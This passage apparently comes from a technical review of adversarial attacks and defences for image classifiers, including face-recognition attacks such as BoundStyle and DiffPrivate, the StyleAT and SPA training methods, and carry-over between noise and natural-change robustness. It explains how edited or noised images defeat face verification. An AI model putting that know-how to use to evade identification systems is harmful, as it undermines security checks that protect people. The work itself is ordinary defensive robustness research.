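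The attribute-guided network classified 76.2% of unaltered tissue images correctly, but 87.9% when an attacker could rotate them, which suggests a fault in the set-up rather than in the search. The attacker could also leave an image unrotated, so the attack should not have raised accuracy. The network may have adapted to images that the spatial transformer had resampled, and then done worse on images that had not gone through it.

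Gao and colleagues also stopped the attack after ten rounds to save time, although accuracy on CelebA levelled off only after about 30. After 50 rounds, the SPA-trained network had 87.0% accuracy, about two points below its 89.1% in the main comparison. The two figures may come from slightly different set-ups, since the ordinary network lost 57% of its starting accuracy in this experiment but 92% of its clean accuracy in the main one.

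### Larger budgets and more attributes

The SPA-trained network's high accuracy on faces depends on the small noise budget. The next table shows how that accuracy changes as the budget approaches the usual 0.031.

| Noise budget | PGD | Generated noise | SPA attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 91.3% | 91.9% | 89.1% |
| 0.02 | 73.2% | 57.2% | 61.2% |
| 0.03 | 57.9% | 47.4% | 45.3% |

Tripling the budget halves accuracy under the joint attack, to 45.3%. The task has only two classes, so a classifier that always gave the more common answer would do better, scoring at least 50% under any attack. The network was probably trained at 0.01, and a fairer test would also train it at the larger budget. At 0.02, generated noise alone again lowers accuracy more than the SPA attack does, by four points.

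The experiment also repeats a test from the main comparison and gets a different result. Under PGD with a budget of 0.01, accuracy was 91.3% in this experiment and 89.7% in the main comparison. This 1.6-point difference is larger than several of the differences between attacks on this network. The published version also reports the SPA attack as having no effect at a budget of zero. That entry must be the clean accuracy, because SPA could still change the smile without pixel noise, and that change alone reduced the ordinary network's accuracy from 95.7% to 88.3%.

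Gao and colleagues also varied the number of attributes, using the PGD-trained network on tissue images. Under the SPA attack, accuracy was 37.3% with rotation, 57.4% with scaling and 30.3% with reshaping. With pairs of these changes it was between 26.3% and 35.8%, and with all three it was 22.1%. As expected, accuracy tended to fall as attributes were added, because each one gives the attacker more options. When the attribute values were random instead of optimised, accuracy with all three was 33.2%, so optimising them lowered it by 11 points. With rotation alone, optimising lowered accuracy by only one point, which fits the earlier finding that gradients are a poor guide to the worst angle.

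PGD noise with no attribute change left the same network with 33.5% accuracy. The joint attack was therefore weaker than plain PGD when it used rotation, scaling, or both, and stronger only when it could also reshape the image. Reshaping is also the change most likely to alter the correct label, since pathologists grade prostate cancer partly by the shape of the glands. These results may contain copying errors too, because five of the 14 accuracies match, to four digits, accuracies in the main comparison for a different attack or network. That count excludes the 37.3% that belongs in both places.

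### Weak rivals and missing tests

AutoAttack would be a useful check on these figures. Gao and colleagues did not use it, though it had been available for three years when the SPA attack appeared. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* and ran it on 49 defended networks. Accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one network, and more than ten points lower for 13.

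Two of the 49 came from Jang and colleagues, whose noise generator the SPA attack uses. AutoAttack lowered their reported accuracy from 37.4% to 35.0% on CIFAR-10, and from 94.6% to 88.0% on MNIST at a budget of 0.3. Almost all of the MNIST drop came from Square Attack, the only component that doesn't use gradients. The best gradient-based component lowered accuracy only to 93.6%. Gao and colleagues tested their defence only with gradient-based attacks, so their figures could also be several points too high.

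The rival defences in the SPA experiment were also weak compared with the networks in Croce and Hein's results. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD kept 88.5% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 0.3, while the PGD-trained network in the SPA experiment kept only 78.4% under PGD at a budget of 0.1. The network that Jang and colleagues trained on generated noise kept 88.0% under AutoAttack at 0.3, while the SPA experiment's version kept 81.4% under PGD at 0.1. The SPA-trained network kept 87.9% under PGD at 0.1, no more than the two older networks kept under a stronger attack with three times the budget.

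Differences in architecture may explain part of the gap, and the older networks did not have to handle rescaled digits. But SPA training's lead over rival methods would probably shrink if those methods were applied as well as their inventors applied them. Training on generated noise is also not an especially strong defence. *Robustness-via-Synthesis* (2021) describes the generator's attacks as strong and diverse, but notes that networks trained on them have lower clean and robust accuracy than the best defences.

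The experiment uses only the ResNet-20 architecture, so it is unknown whether the results hold for larger networks. The paper doesn't link to code or trained networks, which makes it hard for others to run AutoAttack on those networks. The publication record for Gao and colleagues' paper lists two Scopus citations, and nobody seems to have published an independent replication.

A stronger test of the rotation results would need fairly little compute. An evaluator could run 20 steps of PGD at each of the 91 whole-degree rotations from −45 to 45 degrees, which takes 1,820 gradient steps per image. Running AutoAttack at the ten most harmful angles would guard against gradient masking. Computing the union accuracy on the same images would show how much of the damage requires rotation and noise together.

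## Face recognition trained on edited faces with added noise

The SPA experiment used a small network to classify gender from faces 32 pixels wide. In *STYLEAT*, Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) address the harder task of recognising individuals. Their method, StyleAT, trains a network on three versions of each face: the original photograph, an edited version, and the edited version with pixel noise added. They report that StyleAT raises accuracy by up to 28.6 percentage points under their own editing attack, BoundStyle, compared with at most 6.0 points for other defences. They also report a gain of up to 46.3 points under DiffPrivate, an editing attack not used in training. These figures assume an attacker who does not know about the defence, and the gains are much smaller against one who does.

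### When two photographs match

As in the SemanticAdv experiments, the network accepts two photographs as the same person if their embeddings are close enough. Shapira and colleagues measure closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. They set the threshold so that the network wrongly accepts 1% of pairs of different people in Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of face photographs.

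The attacker takes two photographs of one person and edits one until the network rejects the pair. Robust accuracy is the share of same-person pairs that the network still accepts. Shapira and colleagues did not test the reverse attack, in which an edited face passes for somebody else. That attack is also a practical threat, since *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) reports that generated faces impersonated a chosen person to Amazon's face-comparison service with a success rate of over 93%.

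The tests use 216 same-person pairs from LFW and 156 from VGG-Face, another face collection. Shapira and colleagues attacked seven undefended networks and applied StyleAT to two of them, ResNet and RepVGG.

### The BoundStyle attack

BoundStyle edits a face by changing its latent code, the list of numbers that StyleGAN3, a later version of StyleGAN, turns into an image. To find the code for a photograph, the attacker estimates it with an encoder, then refines the estimate by gradient descent until StyleGAN3 produces nearly the same face. Pivotal tuning then adjusts StyleGAN3's weights so that the face can be edited without losing the person's identity.

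The attacker then looks for a small change $\delta$ to the code $l$ that makes the edited face unlike another photograph $x_e$ of the same person:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\beta}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(F(C(G(l+\delta))),\,F(C(x_e))\big)$$

Here $G$ is the generator, $C$ crops and aligns the face, $F$ computes the embedding and $\beta$ is the budget. The search resembles PGD. Each step moves $\delta$ against the gradient and, if the result is longer than $\beta$, shrinks it to length $\beta$. For example, if $\beta = 3$ and a step gives $(3,4)$, which has length 5, the attacker multiplies it by 3/5 to get $(1.8,\,2.4)$.

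BoundStyle can move the code in any direction, whereas the earlier StyleGAN attack of Pérez and colleagues could vary only pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses. To see what BoundStyle changes, Shapira and colleagues extracted the five main directions from the successful and unsuccessful edits together and looked at the faces that followed each direction most closely. They saw ageing, a new nose shape with different lighting, a younger look, a turned head and a change in the width of the face.

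BoundStyle took 8.3 seconds per image and DiffPrivate took 79.1, so only BoundStyle was practical for training. These times appear to exclude preparing the code and the generator, which took about nine days on one graphics processor for the training set, or 15 seconds per training pair.

### Three losses

StyleAT starts from a network that already recognises faces and fine-tunes it on 52,269 same-person pairs. All three losses have the same form. For an anchor photograph $a$, another photograph $p$ of the same person and a photograph $n$ of a stranger, the loss is

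$$\max\{0,\ \mathrm{sim}(n,a)-\mathrm{sim}(p,a)+\mu\}$$

where $\mu$ is a safety margin. If the margin is 0.2 and the anchor has a similarity of 0.6 to the same person and 0.5 to the stranger, the loss is 0.1. It reaches zero once the same person is ahead by at least 0.2. The stranger is always the most similar one in the current batch.

Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses. The clean loss uses the original photograph as the anchor. The edited loss replaces it with a BoundStyle edit, made in only three steps at a budget of 3. The noise loss uses the same edited face with two steps of PGD noise added. The noise budget is 24/255, three times the usual, so the noise may well be visible. The weights, in that order, are 0.35, 0.45 and 0.2 for ResNet and 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 for RepVGG.

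The noise loss therefore trains the network against a composition adversary that first searches for an edit, then for noise. The other two losses use easier images, much as alternating training did for Rowe and colleagues, but no image has noise without an edit. Each training run took about four days on eight graphics processors.

### Accuracy when the attacker knows the defence

The next table shows ResNet's accuracy against an attacker with full access to the trained network. DOA, a rival defence, trains the network on faces partly covered by adversarial patches. DiffPrivate's budget limits how far its own latent code may move, so its numbers are not comparable with BoundStyle's.

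| Test pairs | Training | No attack | BoundStyle, 1 | BoundStyle, 2 | BoundStyle, 3 | DiffPrivate, 4 | DiffPrivate, 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | Ordinary | 99.1% | 93.5% | 70.8% | 39.5% | 71.8% | 33.8% |
| | DOA | 99.1% | 94.9% | 69.4% | 35.4% | 85.6% | 42.6% |
| | StyleAT | 99.5% | 97.7% | 84.3% | 50.7% | 86.6% | 47.2% |
| VGG-Face | Ordinary | 100.0% | 84.0% | 59.6% | 34.6% | 30.3% | 17.4% |
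| | DOA | 99.4% | 82.7% | 55.8% | 28.9% | 38.1% | 16.1% |
| | StyleAT | 100.0% | 88.5% | 65.4% | 35.3% | 41.9% | 18.1% |

The largest gain over ordinary training, across both networks and all budgets, is 15.3 points under BoundStyle and 20.9 under DiffPrivate. ResNet gains 0.7 points on VGG-Face at the largest budgets, or about one pair out of 156.

The gain on LFW at BoundStyle's largest budget is also uncertain. In the table, the ordinary ResNet kept 39.5% accuracy and the StyleAT network kept 50.7%. But the ordinary ResNet kept 50.9% in a separate speed test with the same budget and roughly the same number of steps (30), so two runs of what should be nearly the same attack differ by as much as the defence gains. At a budget of 2, the ordinary ResNet kept 75.0% in the speed test, so StyleAT's 84.3% is still a clear improvement.

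A few pairs also seem to be missing at the largest budget. The ordinary network's unrounded accuracy, 39.52%, corresponds to 83 correct pairs out of 210, but no whole number of pairs out of 216 gives that figure. Perhaps the face detector found no face in some heavily edited images. Counting the missing pairs as successes for the attacker would lower the accuracy figures by only a percentage point or two.

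StyleAT causes almost no measured loss of accuracy on unaltered photographs. The largest drop is 0.6 points, or one pair, for RepVGG on VGG-Face. This is unusual, as *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense* (2026) notes that adversarial training of face-verification networks has often reduced clean accuracy. But the ordinary networks already accept 99% to 100% of these pairs, so the test is too easy to reveal a small loss. A stricter threshold or a collection with harder poses would be a better test.

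### Where the larger gains come from

The main gains reported in the StyleAT paper were measured on images that the attacker made to fool the ordinary network and then showed to the StyleAT network. The paper's introduction gives these gains as 28.6 and 46.3 points, but its results section gives 33.3 and 50.9. The 50.9-point gain is for RepVGG on LFW, where accuracy under DiffPrivate rose from 38.0% to 88.9%. When the attacker targeted the StyleAT network directly, accuracy was 50.0%.

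Part of the gain arises because DiffPrivate images tend to fool only the network they were made for. On LFW, they fooled other undefended networks 43% as often on average. At the largest budget, switching from one undefended network to another would therefore raise average accuracy from about 35% to 72% without any defence. An undefended transformer network kept 90% to 97% accuracy on images made for the convolutional networks, but 49% on images made for itself. StyleAT fine-tunes the original network and so stays closer to it than a different architecture would. The defence therefore probably accounts for some of the gain, but the direct attacks are still the better measure.

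BoundStyle images transfer much better, fooling other networks 76% as often as the network they were made to fool on LFW. By the same calculation, switching networks would raise accuracy by only 13 points, so the gain of about 30 points under this attack is harder to attribute to the switch alone.

### What the noise loss adds

Shapira and colleagues also trained ResNet without the noise loss. The table gives its accuracy on LFW when the attacker has full access.

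| Attack and budget | Ordinary | StyleAT without noise loss | StyleAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoundStyle, 2 | 70.8% | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| BoundStyle, 3 | 39.5% | 51.9% | 50.7% |
| DiffPrivate, 4 | 71.8% | 79.6% | 86.6% |
| DiffPrivate, 5 | 41.7% | 46.3% | 54.2% |
| DiffPrivate, 6 | 33.8% | 38.0% | 47.2% |

The noise loss makes almost no difference under BoundStyle, but it accounts for about two thirds of the gain under DiffPrivate at the two largest budgets. Shapira and colleagues present the improvement under DiffPrivate as evidence that training on edits generalises to unseen editing attacks. The ablation suggests instead that the network improved because it had trained on pixel noise, which DiffPrivate partly relies on. DOA, which never trains on edited faces, does about as well as StyleAT against DiffPrivate on LFW.

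With 216 pairs, the nine-point difference at the largest budget is only borderline statistically significant, and each kind of training was run only once. The experiment also lacks a network trained on noise alone. Shapira and colleagues treat DOA as a close substitute, but it uses patches, which change a small area by a large amount, while bounded noise changes the whole image slightly.

The paper also reports no accuracy under BoundStyle followed by PGD noise, the attack that the noise loss is meant to defend against. It reports none under PGD noise alone either, so we cannot tell how much adding noise to an edit would lower either network's accuracy. The test would need no new training, and the code for both attacks already runs inside the training loop.

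### Noise hidden in a generated face

An image generator trained to draw natural pictures can also produce adversarial noise. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) found an early case in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*. They trained one network to turn aerial photographs into maps and another to turn the maps back into photographs. The restored photographs showed details that the maps seemed to lack, such as a pattern of black dots on a roof that the map drew as plain grey. The first network had stored these details in the map as a faint, fine-grained signal. Random noise of about 1% of the pixel range disrupted the reconstruction, and saving the map as a JPEG destroyed it.

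*DiffPrivate* (Le and Carlsson, 2025) changes photographs so that face-recognition systems cannot identify the people in them. It has two modes. One edits attributes such as a smile through a diffusion autoencoder. The other compresses the face into the latent code of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, and adjusts the code by gradient steps until the face no longer matches. Le and Carlsson designed this second mode for "imperceptible adversarial perturbations" and wanted images with "hidden features that do not match their visual representation". Shapira and colleagues probably tested this mode, because they limit how far the latent code can move. If so, Le and Carlsson intended the hidden noise that Shapira and colleagues found.

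JPEG compression discards fine detail but leaves a wider smile or an older face in place. If compressing an edited image restores the correct match, the attack probably depended on the fine detail. JPEG and similar filters raised accuracy against DiffPrivate by up to 31.5 points, and DiffPure, the purification method described earlier, raised it by up to 36.6. Against BoundStyle, the filters raised accuracy by at most 6.0 points, and DiffPure lowered it by up to 6.0.

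Le and Carlsson had found that filters did little to weaken DiffPrivate's protection. After JPEG compression, 97% of their protected CelebA-HQ faces still escaped recognition, as did 91% of those from another collection. Their threshold accepted only one false match in 1,000, compared with one in 100 for Shapira and colleagues, so faces had to be more alike to match, which made recognition easier to escape. They also set no fixed limit on how far the latent code could move.

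Early stopping could explain more of the disagreement. In the main tests of Shapira and colleagues, DiffPrivate stops as soon as the network rejects the pair. If the threshold is a similarity of 0.30 and the attack stops at 0.29, any disturbance that adds 0.02 restores the match, whether or not the attack used fine detail. An attack that continued to 0.15 would survive the same disturbance. The filter results may therefore partly reflect how close DiffPrivate's images are to the threshold. When Shapira and colleagues switched early stopping off for a different test, the images transferred better between networks (61% instead of 43%), although they caution that the two set-ups are not directly comparable. Repeating the JPEG test without early stopping would help to check this explanation.

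They also subtracted each original image from its edited version and separated the result into coarse and fine wave patterns. For BoundStyle, patterns that repeat up to about 15 times across the image held over 90% of the energy. For DiffPrivate, reaching 90% required including patterns that repeat up to about 30 times. DiffPrivate's changes are therefore finer on average, but this does not show which part of the change fools the network.

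Early stopping affects the ablation much less, because the attacker runs a new search against each trained network and only has to cross the threshold. The benefit of noise training and Le and Carlsson's stated aim are together the best evidence that DiffPrivate's visible edits contain adversarial noise.

### Can an attack be purely semantic?

Shapira and colleagues take the opposite results for BoundStyle as signs that it succeeds through meaningful edits alone. The generator limits what the attacker can produce, but the filter and frequency tests cannot rule out noise. Energy grows with the square of the change, so if an edit changes pixel values by 0.1 on average and noise adds 0.03, about the usual budget, the noise makes up about 8% of the total energy. All of it could fall within the 10% that the frequency test does not examine.

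Adversarial noise need not be fine-grained. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) argues that removing fine detail, as JPEG does, should not be expected to stop worst-case noise. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) ran an ordinary noise attack on face recognition with a budget of 16/255, then repeated it with noise computed on a coarse 64 by 64 grid and enlarged to fit the photograph. Shifting the positions where the system samples the image by half a pixel cut the ordinary attack's success rate by 30.0 percentage points, but the coarse attack's by only 1.2. Before the shift, the coarse noise defeated recognition for 42.9% of photographs without changing expression, age or pose.

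Image generators can also produce coarse changes of this kind. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches a generator's latent space and finds that most of the resulting change is low-frequency. An attack may therefore pass both tests because its noise is smooth.

Some researchers expect generators to remove adversarial noise. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) passes attacks through a diffusion model on the hypothesis that the model suppresses fine-grained and unnatural changes. Le and Carlsson say they intervened deep in the diffusion process because of a similar intuition. How much noise survives probably depends on where the attacker intervenes and how many numbers the attacker can adjust. SemanticAdv adjusts a separate weight for every feature, which leaves far more room to hide noise than a single smile slider does.

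Noise hidden in a generated edit distorts measurements of combined attacks. Suppose a generated edit lowers accuracy to 40%, its visible part alone would have left 60%, and adding explicit noise to the edit lowers accuracy to 35%. Noise would appear to add only five points of damage, when it actually adds 25. A study that calls its attack purely semantic should therefore show that the visible part is enough to cause the errors. One way would be to separate each change into its smooth and fine parts and test each part on the original photograph. Because noise can also be smooth, a stronger check would be to recreate the edit with a few named sliders, or with a second generator, and test whether the network still fails.

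### Does the person survive the edit?

Shapira and colleagues asked 181 people to judge pairs of photographs. In some pairs, one photograph had been edited. The next table compares the share of same-person pairs that people accepted with ResNet's accuracy, averaged over all the LFW and VGG-Face pairs.

| BoundStyle budget | People | Ordinary ResNet | StyleAT ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | about 85% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
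| 1 | 64.8% | 89.5% | 93.8% |
| 1.5 | 57.3% | 79.0% | 87.4% |
| 2 | 48.2% | 66.1% | 76.4% |
| 3 | 33.2% | 37.4% | 44.2% |

At every budget, even the ordinary network accepts more of the edited faces than people do. At a budget of 3, people no longer see two thirds of the edited faces as the same person, so a network that rejects them is arguably right. People are an imperfect standard, since they also rejected about 15% of the unedited pairs, but even the smallest budget lowers their acceptance rate by 20 points. DiffPrivate has the same problem, with acceptance falling from 69.8% at a budget of 2 to 47.0% at 6. Shapira and colleagues describe the largest budgets as stress tests, not realistic attacks.

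StyleAT also trains at a budget of 3. Its edits use fewer steps than those in the user study, but the published procedure always scales them to the full budget. The network therefore learns to match people to many edited faces that a human might take for somebody else. Two of the attack's main directions alter nose shape and face width, which help to tell people apart. A network that ignores these features might accept more lookalikes. The threshold keeps the false-match rate at 1% on ordinary LFW pairs, but nobody has measured that rate for edited faces or close relatives.

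It is also unclear how much of the lost accuracy comes from the edits. On VGG-Face, DiffPrivate's smallest budget lowers ResNet's accuracy from 100% to 77.4%, while on LFW the same budget has no effect. Redrawing the VGG-Face photographs may cause some of the loss before any attack begins, or those pairs may lie closer to the threshold. Testing faces that each generator redraws without an edit would distinguish between these explanations.

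All the attacks are digital, meaning that the attacker uploads an altered file, as someone might when opening a bank account online, and no camera photographs the altered face again. The result also depends on how the system prepares the uploaded image. Parlayıcı and colleagues report that Le and Carlsson's released code feeds the whole image to the network, whereas deployed systems find the face, align it and crop it. In their own tests, this preparation cut the measured success of a standard noise attack by 56%. BoundStyle includes cropping and alignment in its search, so its results should depend less on this difference.

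## How far robustness to one kind carries over to the other

In the experiments described earlier, networks trained only on pixel noise did badly on large rotations and on chains of colour changes, but those experiments were designed to measure combined attacks. Other studies measure carry-over directly by training a network on one kind of change and testing it on another. Their conclusions range from complete independence to strong carry-over, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in how hard the tests were.

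### Ten common changes and four noise attacks

*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (Laugros, Caplier and Ospici, 2019) tested whether each kind of robustness carries over to the other. The researchers began with 17 kinds of image damage that occur in practice and cut the list to ten. They dropped JPEG compression and coarse rounding of pixel values because these hardly affected an ordinary network. They also reduced three kinds of noise to one and four kinds of blur to one, because a network trained on any one noise or blur also resisted the others of its type.

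The networks sorted ImageNet photographs into birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish. Laugros and colleagues scored each network by the share of its clean accuracy that it kept:

$$R=\frac{\text{accuracy on changed images}}{\text{accuracy on unaltered images}}$$

The ordinary network was 83% accurate on unaltered images, so a score of 0.90 means it was about 75% accurate on the changed ones.

A network trained on all ten common changes averaged 0.97 on them, compared with 0.85 for the ordinary network, but it scored only 0.01 under PGD noise, where the ordinary network scored 0.00. Four more networks were trained on noise attacks, with budgets between 0.005 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The one trained on PGD scored 0.42 under PGD. On the ten common changes, all four averaged 0.84 or 0.85, about the same as the ordinary network. Laugros and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of robustness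 are independent.

The scores for the individual changes tell a different story. The next table compares the ordinary network with the PGD-trained one.

| Change | Ordinary | PGD-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Random noise | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Interference pattern | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Vertical flip | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Obstruction | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Rotation | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Colour | 0.72 | 0.69 |
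| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Translation | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Contrast | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Average | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Noise training had large effects, but the gains add up to 0.38 and the losses to 0.34, so they almost cancel. The zero average change depends on which image changes are on the list. If all three noises and all four blurs had stayed on it, the average would probably have risen. On the six colour and geometric changes alone, the average falls from 0.86 to 0.80. Noise training was mildly harmful for the attribute changes that matter in combined attacks, and the drop on contrast and brightness matches what Hsiung and colleagues later found.

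Dividing by clean accuracy can also hide a loss of accuracy. If noise training lowered clean accuracy from 83% to 78% and the score stayed at 0.85, accuracy on the changed images would fall from 71% to 66%. Laugros and colleagues do not report the clean accuracy of their noise-trained networks. They applied each change separately, so they did not test combined attacks in this experiment.

### Training on natural changes

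Two later papers report that training on natural changes does protect against adversarial noise. Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020), in *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, used six changes: elastic deformation, a dark shape covering part of the image, random noise, a wave-like distortion, weaker colours and blur. They adjusted the strength of each change, and of an adversarial noise attack, until each lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by ten percentage points. They then trained separate networks for each change on a mix of changed and unaltered images.

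Training on natural changes recovered all the accuracy that the noise attack had removed on a dataset of bird species and another of car models. On two animal and object datasets, it cut the loss of accuracy from ten points to two or three, and on CIFAR-10 it raised accuracy under attack above the ordinary network's accuracy on clean images. Adversarial training, by contrast, made most natural changes more harmful, and in some cases doubled the loss of accuracy, for example when a shape covered part of a bird.

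Gulshad and Smeulders (2021), in *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, trained first on clean images alone and then added the changed ones. They added a sixth dataset, STL-10, which has ten broad classes like CIFAR-10. Training on natural changes again improved robustness to noise. Adversarial training looked less harmful than before on the datasets with broad classes. It helped against every natural change on STL-10 and against random noise and covered areas on CIFAR-10, but it still reduced robustness to natural changes on the datasets with many similar classes.

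### Why the results disagree

Gulshad and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Laugros and colleagues to the tuning. That is probably right, but the tuning also made their noise attack extremely weak. Noise of 8/255 reduces an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to zero, so an attack that lowers accuracy by only ten points must use far less noise.

Gulshad and Smeulders report a mean squared difference of 0.02 between clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images, compared with 12 for random noise and 603 for the wave distortion. A mean of 603 is possible only if pixel values run from 0 to 255. On that scale, 0.02 corresponds to a typical change of about 0.14, more than fifty times smaller than the usual budget of 8. Saving the attacked image as an ordinary file would probably erase the attack, because pixel values would be rounded to whole numbers.

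It is also unclear whether the attacker targeted the retrained networks. Both papers define an adversarial image as one that fools the ordinary classifier, and the later paper's accuracy formula applies the retrained classifier to such images. If the attacker did not run a new search against the retrained networks, the images were only just past the ordinary network's decision boundary, and almost any retraining could move the boundary enough to classify them correctly.

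In one result that fits this explanation, a CIFAR-10 network trained on several natural changes at once was 94.8% accurate on clean images and 94.6% accurate on adversarial ones. By contrast, the network that Laugros and colleagues trained on ten changes lost 99% of its accuracy under PGD. Testing a second ordinary network, trained from a different random start, on the same adversarial images would show how much of the recovery depends on natural changes.

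The papers disagree less about the opposite direction, whether noise training helps against natural changes. Laugros and colleagues divide accuracy on changed images by clean accuracy, whereas Gulshad and colleagues compare everything with the ordinary network's clean accuracy, so any loss on clean images counts as a loss of robustness. The tasks also differ. Unlike telling a bird from a fish, telling 200 bird species apart depends on small details that noise training may teach a network to ignore.

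Neither group searched for the worst natural change. Suppose a network fails at one in twenty rotation angles for each image. Random rotation then lowers its accuracy by five points, but an attacker who can choose the angle defeats it every time. Good results on random rotations are therefore weak evidence of robustness to the rotation attacks in the earlier experiments.

### Attacks left out of training

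A defence that trains on a list of attacks should also help against attacks not on the list. Laugros and colleagues tested this by leaving out one common change at a time. Training on the other nine changes raised the score for random noise only slightly, from 0.81 to 0.83, whereas including random noise in training raised it to 0.96.

Gulshad and Smeulders found more carry-over on CIFAR-10. They trained a network on images that each combined elastic deformation, occlusion, random noise and weaker colours. This reduced the accuracy loss under two changes absent from training, from 10.2 points to 5.1 for wave distortion and from 10.5 to 3.6 for blur. The study is one of the few in this literature to train on combined changes, although its test images had only one change each.

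Random changes are easier to handle than attacks that adapt to the network. In 2019 Kang and colleagues built a framework of adaptive attacks to test networks against threats not anticipated in training. The attacks include simulated snow and fog, wood-grain textures, kaleidoscope patterns and whirlpool distortions. According to Gulshad and colleagues, Kang's team argued that testing against a single type of attack does not show a network's full robustness.

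*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* measures carry-over between pairs of eleven attacks, eight from that framework and three using bounded noise. The researchers started with a CIFAR-10 network that already resisted $\ell_\infty$ noise, trained it for three epochs (passes through the training data) on one attack at a time, and recorded the change in accuracy under all eleven. Further $\ell_\infty$ training raised accuracy by an average of 2.8 points, while training on wood-grain textures lowered it by 10.8 points and training on JPEG-like damage lowered it by 9.0. Although training on $\ell_\infty$ noise helped against $\ell_2$ noise, whose overall length is limited, the reverse training hurt.

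These figures probably mix carried-over robustness with recovery from damage done earlier in training. Training on Gabor noise, a pattern of small striped patches, appeared to help most, raising accuracy under all three kinds of bounded noise by 14 to 26 points. That gain is implausibly large for a network that began with good resistance to $\ell_\infty$ noise. The same network seems to have been trained on one attack after another, so the Gabor stage may have repaired damage from earlier stages. Restarting from the original network for each attack would separate the two effects.

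Some defences train on images from a generative model to protect against attacks that were not specified in advance. Xie and colleagues tested one of these, PUAT, on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 25.5% under $\ell_\infty$ noise but only 1.2% under ACE, an attack that applies a colour filter to the whole image, and between 1.2% and 17.1% under four other colour attacks.

### Treating the aims as competitors

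If training for one kind of robustness reduces the other, a designer has to choose a compromise. A network is Pareto optimal when no other network does better on one aim without doing worse on another. Sun and colleagues look for such networks by balancing four losses during training: on clean images, under noise, under small displacements of individual pixels, and under rotation and translation.

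Each loss $L_i$ has a weight $\alpha_i$, and the weights add up to 1. After every batch of images, the method chooses the weights that minimise

$$\sum_{i,j}\mathbb{E}\big[(\alpha_iL_i-\alpha_jL_j)^2\big]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_{i\ne\text{clean}}\alpha_i\,\mathbb{E}[L_i]=r$$

The sum is small when all the weighted losses are about equal, which stops the strongest attack from dominating. Suppose the losses stay at 0.5 on clean images and at 2, 1 and 2 under the three attacks. Weights of 0.5, 0.125, 0.25 and 0.125 make every weighted loss 0.25, so the three attacks together contribute 0.75. If the designer sets $r$ above 0.75, weight shifts from the clean images to the attacks.

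The next table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over several attack strengths. The labels "max" and "avg" refer to the two union methods of Tramèr and Boneh.

| Training | Noise | Small displacements | Rotation and translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.8% | 9.3% | 57.3% |
| Noise | 70.2% | 72.3% | 18.9% |
| Spatial | 12.1% | 83.6% | 41.0% |
| Max | 52.0% | 85.3% | 40.1% |
| Avg | 49.7% | 79.9% | 65.0% |
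| Pareto | 51.7% | 80.4% | 66.4% |

Noise training cut accuracy under rotation and translation by two thirds. Avg training avoided this drop but lost 20 points of accuracy under noise. Pareto training scored between half a point and two points higher than Avg training on each measure, and its advantage grew when the noise budget in training was 16/255. At that budget, Avg training reduced clean accuracy to 56.4%, while one setting of Pareto training kept it at 71.7% with similar total robustness.

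The column for rotation and translation is the least reliable because the attack searches by gradients. Engstrom and colleagues used a grid search to reduce an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 2.8%, and although the budgets differ, the 57.3% here is probably far too high. Sun and colleagues combined displacements with rotation and translation in one spatial attack, but they tested noise separately. The table therefore shows one network's accuracy against several attacks, each limited to one kind of change.

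### Choosing one attack at a time

Training on many attacks is slow when every step runs all of them. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* treats choosing an attack for each step as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which the value of each option must be learned by trying it. At each step, its method, CAS, picks one of 21 attacks: three kinds of bounded noise and 18 visible changes, which the paper calls semantic.

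An attack earns a reward $R_v$ if its own loss has been falling, and a further reward if the losses under other attacks fell while it was in use. Its score is

$$\exp(\alpha R_v)+\sqrt{\frac{2\log N}{N_v}}$$

where $N_v$ counts how often CAS has picked this attack and $N$ is the total for all attacks. The second term favours attacks that it has rarely tried. With $\alpha=10$ and $N=100$, an attack with a reward of 0.05 and 25 earlier picks scores 2.26. An attack with no reward and only four picks scores 2.52, so CAS is more likely to try it next, if the two have equal importance.

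| Training on CIFAR-10 | No attack | Bounded noise | Visible changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 82.9% | 31.1% | 35.9% |
| Random choice of attack | 84.6% | 53.8% | 49.0% |
| All 21, averaged | 84.6% | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| All 21, conflicts removed | 84.4% | 53.8% | 50.4% |
| CAS | 85.3% | 52.9% | 50.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from including the attacks at all. Choosing them with CAS instead of at random gains 1.7 points on visible changes and loses 0.9 on noise. The main advantage of CAS over the methods that run all 21 attacks is speed, as it took about 40 minutes instead of about 13 hours.

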